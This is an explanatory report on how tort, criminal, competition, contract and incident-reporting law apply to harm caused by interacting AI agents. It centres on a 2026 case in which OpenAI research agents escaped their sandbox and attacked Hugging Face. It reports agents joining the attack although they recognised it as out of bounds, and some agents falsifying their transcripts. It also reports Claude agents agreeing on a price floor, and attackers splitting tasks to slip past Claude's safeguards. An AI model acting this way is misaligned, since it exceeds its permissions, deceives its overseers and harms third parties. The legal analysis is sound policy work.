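Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact, but its wording seems broad enough to cover all three. The larger gap is that the law leaves other defences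 open, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, including the argument that others share responsibility, so each company can still blame the other two.

### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Suppose the fish would have stayed frozen if the owner's agent had written "6 July", if the contractor's agent had asked about the date, or if the switching company's agent had checked with the neighbour. Each firm's failure is then a cause of the loss. This helps the wholesaler, but the court can't use the test to decide which failure mattered most, so it needs another basis for dividing the loss.

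The "but for" test gives the wrong answer when each act would have been enough by itself to cause the whole loss. Suppose instead that the owner's agent and the contractor's agent had each separately told the switching company to cut the power on 7 June. The fish would have thawed even if only one of them had given the instruction, so under the test neither instruction caused the loss.

Courts have long dealt with damage that has more than one cause. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway may have merged with another fire before it burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone.

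Legal scholars have developed a more exact test, known as NESS, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Suppose the switching software cuts the power once three agents confirm the date, and five agents confirm it. No single confirmation was necessary, because the other four were enough, and none was sufficient alone. But each was a necessary part of a group of three that was sufficient, so each counts as a cause. The test could also help with the flour weekend, where no single order or estimate was decisive. However, it can count tiny contributions as causes, so a court still has to decide which are too small to matter.

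Sometimes the claimant can't find out whose act did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. The same approach could work if the owner's and contractor's agents had both sent careless instructions through a shared account and the log did not record which one took effect. The ruling relied on both hunters having been at fault, so the approach would not work against a thousand agents of which only one had been careless.

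A second California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), deals with a claimant who can't tell what happened. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court required the doctors and nurses who had treated him to explain themselves. It applied res ipsa loquitur, the rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. Gabison and Xian think courts may do the same when a multi-agent system is too complex or opaque to explain, which would turn negligence into something close to strict liability. There is a good argument for applying the rule here, because the three firms hold the logs and the wholesaler has none. But the doctors and nurses were treating one patient together, whereas firms whose agents met by chance may know little more than the wholesaler does.

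Replaying an incident with language-model agents creates a further difficulty, because it yields only a probability. Suppose investigators rerun the fish case 100 times and the fish thaw in 80 runs. They then make the switching company's agent email the neighbour first, and the fish still thaw in 50 runs because the reply comes too late. If the email never makes things worse, the missing check explains this share of the losses:

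(80 − 50) / 80 = 37.5%

A claimant normally has to show that a failure was more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. The wholesaler would therefore lose its claim against the switching company, even though the missing check raised the risk considerably.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares such problems with medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether better treatment would have saved a patient. He concludes that tort law needs to be refined rather than replaced. Some American courts let patients recover for a lost chance of survival. By the same reasoning, the switching company would owe 37.5% of $900,000, or $337,500. But courts have mostly limited this approach to medical cases. Reruns of an AI agent are also only as reliable as the investigators' reconstruction of what it could see at the time.

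### Dividing $900,000

Suppose the court finds all three firms liable. It puts 50% of the fault on the contractor, which coordinated the job, 30% on the warehouse owner and 20% on the switching company. The contractor is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can collect the whole loss from any responsible firm. Under purely several liability, each firm owes only its own share:

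| | Joint and several | Purely several |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor (50%, insolvent) | $0 | $0 |
| Warehouse owner (30%) | $540,000 | $270,000 |
| Switching company (20%) | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| Total the wholesaler receives | $900,000 | $450,000 |

The first column assumes that the two solvent firms split the full $900,000 in proportion to their fault, 30 to 20. But the wholesaler could collect all of it from the switching company, which would then have to recover $540,000 from the warehouse owner.

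Either rule is unfair to somebody. Several liability leaves an innocent wholesaler with half the loss, while joint and several liability makes the switching company pay at least twice its share because another firm went bankrupt. The argument for joint and several liability is that the switching company could have refused work from a contractor without money or insurance, while the wholesaler had no say in which firms worked together. That rule gives firms a reason to let their agents deal only with partners that can pay.

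American states apply joint and several liability differently. California applies it to economic losses, such as the fish, but not to losses such as pain and suffering. Some other states apply it only to defendants above a certain share of the fault. If the threshold were 50%, only the insolvent contractor would reach it, and the wholesaler would again get $450,000.

Gabison and Xian expect joint and several liability to appeal to courts in multi-agent cases because it avoids a long dispute between experts over how much each agent contributed. Good records of the agents' exchanges would make it easier to divide the loss, but an insolvent firm would still be unable to pay its share.

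### What the firms can settle by contract

The three firms could have agreed in advance who would pay. For example, the contractor might have promised to cover any loss the warehouse owner suffered because of the contractor's agent. Such a promise does not bind the wholesaler, who can still sue the owner. The owner can then only recover the money from the contractor, and the promise is worth nothing once the contractor is insolvent. A requirement to carry insurance would have protected the owner better.

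Contracts also tend to favour the stronger party. Interface warns that firms that deploy AI often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than their suppliers. Customers may bear unexpected losses too. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client.

The contractor's agent found the switching company's agent in a directory, so the two firms may not have negotiated any terms. The directory's operator could require every firm it lists to accept standard terms on who pays for what. Gabison and Xian suggest that a platform might be liable too, depending on how much control it has over the agents that use it.

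### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The summer's incidents have led to lawsuits, but none so far would test how several firms should share a loss. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue.

On 29 September 2026, the legal non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST is suing under California's computer access and unfair competition laws and says the incident diverted its work and resources. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from accessing others' computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

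California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers conduct endangering the public at large. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, other developers will find it harder to call similar attacks unforeseeable. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face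 hack*).

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes the more traditional claims of negligence and product liability, but it dates from 1 June, before the attack. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a case about ChatGPT's safety for its users.

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a court can hold it responsible without deciding which agent did what. A court could not do that with the warehouse owner, the contractor and the switching company. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

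### Europe's new product rules

In the EU, software will soon clearly count as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers AI systems, and makers will be liable even if they were not at fault. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a maker that still controls its software can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide security updates.

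Not every country will meet the deadline. Januschewsky reports that on 4 December, five days before it, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. An EU directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old law for a while. Courts should still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

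The fish wholesaler could not claim under the directive if its case arose in Europe, because the directive covers damage only to natural persons, not companies (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). It also excludes property used only for business, so a fishmonger who traded in their own name could not claim either. A family whose home freezer thawed in the same power cut could claim for its food without proving carelessness. If several makers were liable for the same damage, the family could claim the full amount from any one of them. But ActuIA points out that the directive does not cover money an agent loses, which is likely to be the most common harm from agents that buy and sell.

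The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. In some cases, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. This might have helped people harmed by several companies' agents, because these people often have little evidence of their own.

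The withdrawal is still controversial. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act mainly sets duties that authorities enforce and does not give victims a right to compensation. One Green member also wants liability to cover development and testing. That would matter for an incident like July's, because the product rules apply only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI had not released the research model. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to an AI system.

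### Who should pay?

One option is to make the deployer pay, since it decides what its agent may do. The contractor could have required a human to approve any power cut. Economists who study law generally favour putting liability on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. But a deployer can't retrain the model it uses or inspect the other firms' agents. If deployers always paid, developers would also have less reason to fix a fault that only shows up when agents interact.

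Interface proposes moving liability from the user towards the developer as agents become more autonomous. It describes five levels, from agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision to agents that decide and act with hardly any human involvement. British law similarly moves responsibility from the person inside a self-driving car towards the companies behind the technology when the car is driving itself. The contractor's agent, which hired a subcontractor unasked, would be near the top of the scale. Interface warns that users may carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents because they expect someone else to pay, so it would keep some liability on the user. Another weakness is that the levels describe one agent at a time, while three closely limited agents can still form a system that nobody supervises as a whole.

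Srinivasan suggests one possibility, a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer can show otherwise. The wholesaler would then not have to trace responsibility through the chain of agents. Gabison and Xian object that if only the coordinator is liable, nobody has an incentive to improve the agents it gives work to. There may also be no clear coordinator, as in the flour weekend, when there was none, or in July, when there were several.

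Support for strict liability grew after the Hugging Face attack. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would apply the American rules for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to advanced AI because it creates risks that no amount of care can fully remove. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants changes that would hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

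Strict liability is easier to justify for models that can break into computers than for an agent that books electricians. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that it could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for whatever its customers do with a model might well prefer to run those businesses itself. A more basic problem with harm from several agents is that the wholesaler would still have to prove who caused the loss.

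Compulsory insurance could compensate the wholesaler before anyone settles which company was responsible. Under the British rules for self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from the responsible company. If every firm that deployed an agent had to carry similar insurance, the contractor's insolvency would matter much less.

Agents can all fail at once, which is a problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a $900,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $9 million. If all the firms use the same model and one flaw affects them all on the same day, the average cost per year is still $9 million, but the insurer owes $9 billion at once. An insurer that had set aside only enough for an ordinary year would go bankrupt.

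Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, optional standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A firm that relies on its ordinary policy could therefore have no cover for its agents. A law that made insurance compulsory would also have to ensure that someone offered it.

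Insurance also works only if someone buys it. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not apply to agents with no owner. British motor insurers jointly fund compensation for the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and a similar fund could pay people harmed by agents that nobody can trace. Careful firms would then pay, through their premiums, for harm caused by agents they had nothing to do with.

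## How do laws that require intent or agreement apply to agents?

The fish wholesaler can win compensation without proving that anyone intended its fish to thaw, but some other laws apply only if a person meant to do something, knew about it or agreed to it. Criminal law usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind because, as Just Security explains, society mostly reserves punishment for people who deliberately do wrong. The ban on cartels applies only if competitors have made an agreement, and a contract requires two parties who consent.

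Laws that require intent or agreement are hard to apply when software selected the act. An agent can break into a computer, but the law does not recognise it as having a state of mind, and the person who set it up may have intended something quite different.

The mismatch gets worse when the agents have different owners. Suppose one firm's agent finds a stranger's password and posts it on a forum, a second firm's agent tries it and reports that it works, and a third firm's agent uses it to download a customer list. A person who did this on purpose would be committing a crime, but nobody at the three firms planned a break-in, and perhaps nobody knew of one.

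### Who "accessed" the computer?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information from it. The Act also punishes intruders who cause damage, more severely if they were reckless, but the access itself must be intentional. Victims can sue under the Act over some intrusions, for example if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, but not over negligently designed software.

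In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, American judges had to decide who accesses a website when an agent uses it for a customer. Perplexity's shopping agent, the Assistant, used Amazon customers' accounts at their request, although Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A district court banned this in March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban because it thought the customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon tried again in September and lost, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

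The result depended on how the Assistant worked. It sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, and only the customer's computer communicated with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a court could rule differently on an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from the AI company's servers. Amazon may have other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

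The user is also harder to identify once agents delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent asks the sourcing firm's agent to compare prices, and the sourcing agent logs in to a mill's website against the mill's wishes. The user could be the hotel manager, who has never heard of the mill, or the sourcing firm, which never told its agent to log in. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if the AI company is not responsible. The judges had also worried about users, because Amazon's reading of the Act might have made people criminals for using a shopping agent.

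### Did OpenAI intend to enter Hugging Face?

In July, OpenAI itself, rather than a customer, set the tasks and ran the agents, so a court that treats the agents as tools would probably conclude that OpenAI was using them. Intent is harder to prove. Peter Salib, a law professor, says on a podcast by Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, that people at OpenAI "really didn't want" their models to attack Hugging Face.

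One possible solution is to look at the agents' purposes. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, and that the Act requires nothing more. It cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should understand legal intent functionally, judging it by how a system behaves, not whether it has a mind. But if an agent is only a tool, its purposes do not automatically become its owner's. Lowenstein similarly argues that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems does not by itself settle any legal test of intent.

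*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues instead that a company might be liable for recklessness if it ran a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet. The weakness of this theory is that recklessness in the Act applies to the damage, and a prosecutor would first have to prove intentional access. The paper cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

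A prosecutor could also argue wilful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that disabled safety controls and ignored warnings could matter here, and OpenAI had some of both. Its staff saw the agents' message board on 27 June and let the tests continue. However, wilful blindness requires a choice not to find out, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff made that choice or failed to see why the warnings mattered. On the public evidence, a criminal case under the CFAA looks difficult. It would be easier against a company that ran the same kind of test today, because that company could hardly claim it didn't know what might happen.

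The legal non-profit LASST's lawsuit under California's computer access law may have better prospects on this point. That law also covers a person who causes access, which better describes OpenAI's role. LASST would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. California separately bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but a claimant must still prove every element of the claim.

British law has the same difficulty. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires "intent to secure access" to a program or data.

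The owners of the three agents that shared a password would probably not be convicted under either law, unless someone at one of the firms knew what was happening. The CFAA also punishes conspiracy, but conspiracy requires an agreement between people.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. If two petrol stations keep their prices high just by watching each other's signs, they usually break no law, even if drivers pay as much as they would to a cartel. A court could order the owners to stop meeting in secret, but could hardly order them to ignore each other's prices. Most of the behaviour that economists have measured in pricing algorithms may therefore be lawful.

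Shared software is riskier because it can connect competitors that never speak to one another. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City allege that the hotels all fed confidential prices and occupancy figures into one program, which recommended a rate for each. Rates rose even as occupancy fell. A district court dismissed the case in 2024, partly because the hotels started using the software at different times over 14 years and could still set their own prices.

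On 29 July 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, the Third Circuit revived hotel guests' claim of price-fixing by algorithm. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim go forward. The judges relied on allegations that the hotels had pooled private data and accepted about 90% of the program's recommended rates. The guests also alleged that hotels were supposed to override the program only in extreme circumstances, and that it scored them on how often they did. If the guests can prove all this, a jury could infer that each hotel had joined a common plan, knowing that its rivals would not undercut it.

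A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a case about Las Vegas hotels that used the same software. Arnold & Porter consider the two rulings compatible because the guests who sued had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's secrets with another, and on appeal they had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves. Holland & Knight (2026) found a similar distinction in earlier cases.

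RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, has changed its business because of such claims. It settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability. The settlement bars RealPage from selling algorithms that use sensitive data from competitors if the data is less than a year old or concerns current leases, according to Mondaq's *2025 antitrust round up*. A court has also approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

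Three states have gone further than the federal courts. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. A business may not use such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also may not coerce another business into adopting the recommended price, even without an agreement. People who sue under California's competition law also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) calls it an open question whether federal courts will apply this easier standard.

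Connecticut and New York restrict software that sets rents. Connecticut makes an exception for public data about competitors, but New York does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked New York's law because RealPage was "marginally" likely to prove that the law regulates protected speech. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

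### Two mills, two sales agents

Suppose two textile mills each use an AI agent to set the price of towels. If one supplier runs both agents and lets each use the other mill's private order book, the arrangement resembles the one in Atlantic City. If each agent reads only the other mill's public prices and learns that undercutting starts a price war, there is probably no agreement, even in California. Two agents that run on the same language model might count as a shared pricing method there, but using such a method is illegal only with an agreement or coercion.

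Now suppose the agents promise each other in messages not to sell a towel for less than £6, without telling anyone. Claude agents did something similar in Anthropic's pricing experiment. If two sales managers made this promise, it would be an ordinary cartel, and their employers would be liable even if the directors knew nothing. It would be odd if the mills could avoid liability by giving the managers' jobs to software. Prosecuting the mills would be harder, since the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal competition cases require proof of intent.

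Some critics want courts to pay less attention to agreements. Mealey's *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (2025) reports that two groups urged the Third Circuit to focus on how conduct affects prices, arguing that AI will let cartels form without any human contact. This approach would cover agents that never communicate as well as agents that exchange promises. But it could also make an honest seller liable for happening to match a rival's price, and a judge would still have to tell that seller what to do differently.

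### Contracts that no human has read

Contract law has the clearest rules for agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to act or respond without human review. If the hotel and the mill were American, an order between their agents could therefore bind both firms without their managers knowing about it.

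In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action. If a hotel's own agent orders from a mill, the hotel is clearly the user. If a sourcing firm's agent places the order for the hotel, each could claim the other was the user, so their contract should specify which of them is.

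The American act lets a person cancel a purchase after a slip such as typing 3,000 instead of 300, if the seller's program gave no chance to correct it and the buyer acts quickly. The act does not extend this protection to an agent's error. If the hotel's agent mistakenly orders 3,000 towels instead of 300 from the mill's agent, the hotel has to rely on the general law of mistake, and it will usually have to pay unless the mill had reason to know of the error.

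Under the UNCITRAL model law, the mill could not hold the hotel to the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and the mill knew or should have known this. But perhaps no person at the mill saw the order, only another agent.

Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's trading program then offered to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, at its fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit. Quoine's software bought ether at about that price for customers whose loans it was closing, although the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. When Quoine noticed that B2C2 had been paid about 250 times the market price, it reversed the trades.

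The court held that Quoine had no right to do so. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not foreseen anyone trading at that price by mistake. Lord Mance disagreed. He said the court should consider what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and that any such trader would have spotted the error at once.

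The majority's approach suits a program whose author chose its prices in advance, but not language-model agents. If the mill's agent mistakenly offers towels at 5p each and the hotel's agent buys them all, no programmer at the hotel's AI supplier will have considered towels at all. The hotel's agent might have written in its reasoning that the price must be a mistake. A court could treat this as the hotel's knowledge, as it often would with a human buyer's thoughts, but an agent's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acted. Lord Mance's approach avoids the problem because a judge only has to decide what a sensible person would have thought of the price.

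### Whose conduct should count?

The simplest general rule would treat everything an agent does as its principal's own act. This is fair in contract law, where a firm that profits from its agent's good bargains should also honour the bad ones. It would also stop the mills from delegating their cartel to software. In criminal law, however, the rule could make a manager guilty of hacking when they only wanted to buy towels. It might also punish the wrong firm if each agent in a chain passes the job to the next.

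Another option is to replace intent with a duty of care. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, argues that the main questions are about the organisation behind the agent, such as whether it knew what the agent could do and restricted it properly. Under such a rule, a prosecutor could rely on OpenAI's response to the June alert without proving that anyone intended a break-in. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that British law may have a gap here, and raises the possibility of making it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online.

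The danger is that companies would run fewer tests of the worst their models can do, or disclose less about the results. Fines would carry less of this risk than prison sentences. A duty of care is also hard to apply to prices. A firm can take precautions against a break-in, but it is unclear what precaution would stop a pricing agent from learning that price cuts are unprofitable.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals tell them to. The law would place duties on agents without giving them rights. This could prevent harm instead of assigning blame afterwards, and it would help most against principals who want a crime committed and are willing to let software take the blame. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, which is some evidence that this can work, but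 many others recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway.

Even an agent that always obeyed the law would need to know what the law is. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about Perplexity's Assistant within five months, and an agent that buys from abroad may have to obey several countries' laws at once. Obeying the law also doesn't prevent harm when every step is legal. For example, the two mills' agents could follow competition law exactly and still keep towels at £6.

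The most radical proposal is to give agents their own legal status, as the law does with companies, so that they could own money, make contracts and pay for the damage they caused. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 the Parliament had decided this was unnecessary. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Simon Goldstein defend some rights for a different reason. They argue that AI systems able to own property and make binding contracts would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them.

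Their argument is about future systems with their own goals and does little to solve the present problem. An agent with no money can't pay damages, and a firm could assign its riskiest work to an agent that owned nothing. Punishment would have little effect on software that its owner can copy or delete. A court would also have to decide who the defendant was. Nearly all the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board ran on one model, and they could count as one legal person or as 1,200.

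## Which incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Courts and prosecutors can act only on incidents they hear about, and a company whose agents have caused harm may prefer not to disclose it. Reporting laws therefore require companies to report incidents to a public authority. The European Commission wants these reports to help it detect risks early, hold companies to account, act quickly and build public trust. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that AI companies know far more than governments about what their systems do, and that reports of real events narrow this gap.

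Reporting is harder when agents interact, because each company sees only its own part of the incident. Suppose two neighbouring towns use AI systems from different developers to control their traffic lights. Each system relieves its own jams by sending cars towards the other town. An ambulance gets stuck on the road between them and the patient dies. Each developer checks its system, finds that it worked as designed, and concludes that it has nothing to report.

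Harm can also build up from events too small to report. If two mills' pricing agents add £1 to the price of every towel, a hotel that orders 300 towels loses £300. Across 10,000 such hotels, the loss is £3 million, but no single order looks like an incident.

Sometimes the victim notices an incident first. In July, Hugging Face could describe the attack but could not identify whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them to the attack.

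### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the developer of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products, in the country where the incident happened. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

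- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. The developer can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

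The "reasonable likelihood" test helps with interacting agents because a developer doesn't have to be sure that its system caused the harm. If both traffic systems count as high-risk, both developers should report the death once they suspect a connection to their systems. But they may never suspect one, since each sees only its own traffic lights.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the logging duties, delayed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But companies may have nothing to report under Article 73 yet, because the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Systems already on the market when those rules start will be covered only if their design later changes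 significantly. The first compulsory reports may therefore not arrive until December 2027. This is an inference from the text, not an official position, but the law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties when it described the planned delay.

### A critique the Commission has not answered

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

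The best-known criticism of the draft therefore remains unresolved. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes one system causes each incident in a single occurrence. They also object that it gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. Two of the paper's three authors work at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

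The first objection applies more to the draft than to the law. The Act covers incidents that a system leads to indirectly, and its definition of foreseeable misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems. The draft also lists "unexpected behaviors" as a possible malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton. A regulator could read this language to include the traffic jam, though a sentence in the final guidance would make that clear to developers.

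Repeated small events are a more serious problem, because the deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of a specific serious incident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers split their work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude. It is unclear which task would have started the deadline running.

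The Act lets outsiders complain to the authorities, and the July amendment allows the EU's AI Office to act on complaints about the systems it supervises. But a complaint is about a company that has broken the rules, and the dead patient's family would not know which developer to complain about or whether either had broken any rule.

### Rules for the most advanced models

California and New York regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law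 Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In November, New York opened the online portal where large developers must register. There is no federal equivalent, though the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create one.

Arnold and Llerena note that both states, and Illinois in its SB 315, define a critical safety incident identically. It can be:

- theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
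- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a catastrophe in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe.

The deception category does not require actual harm, but it excludes tests designed to elicit the deception.

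The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose this risk. The duty has applied since August 2025, though the AI Office gained its full enforcement role only a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has also published a reporting form and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

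### Was the July attack reportable?

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July and found each part uncertain. For instance, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR and Redwood investigators later found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

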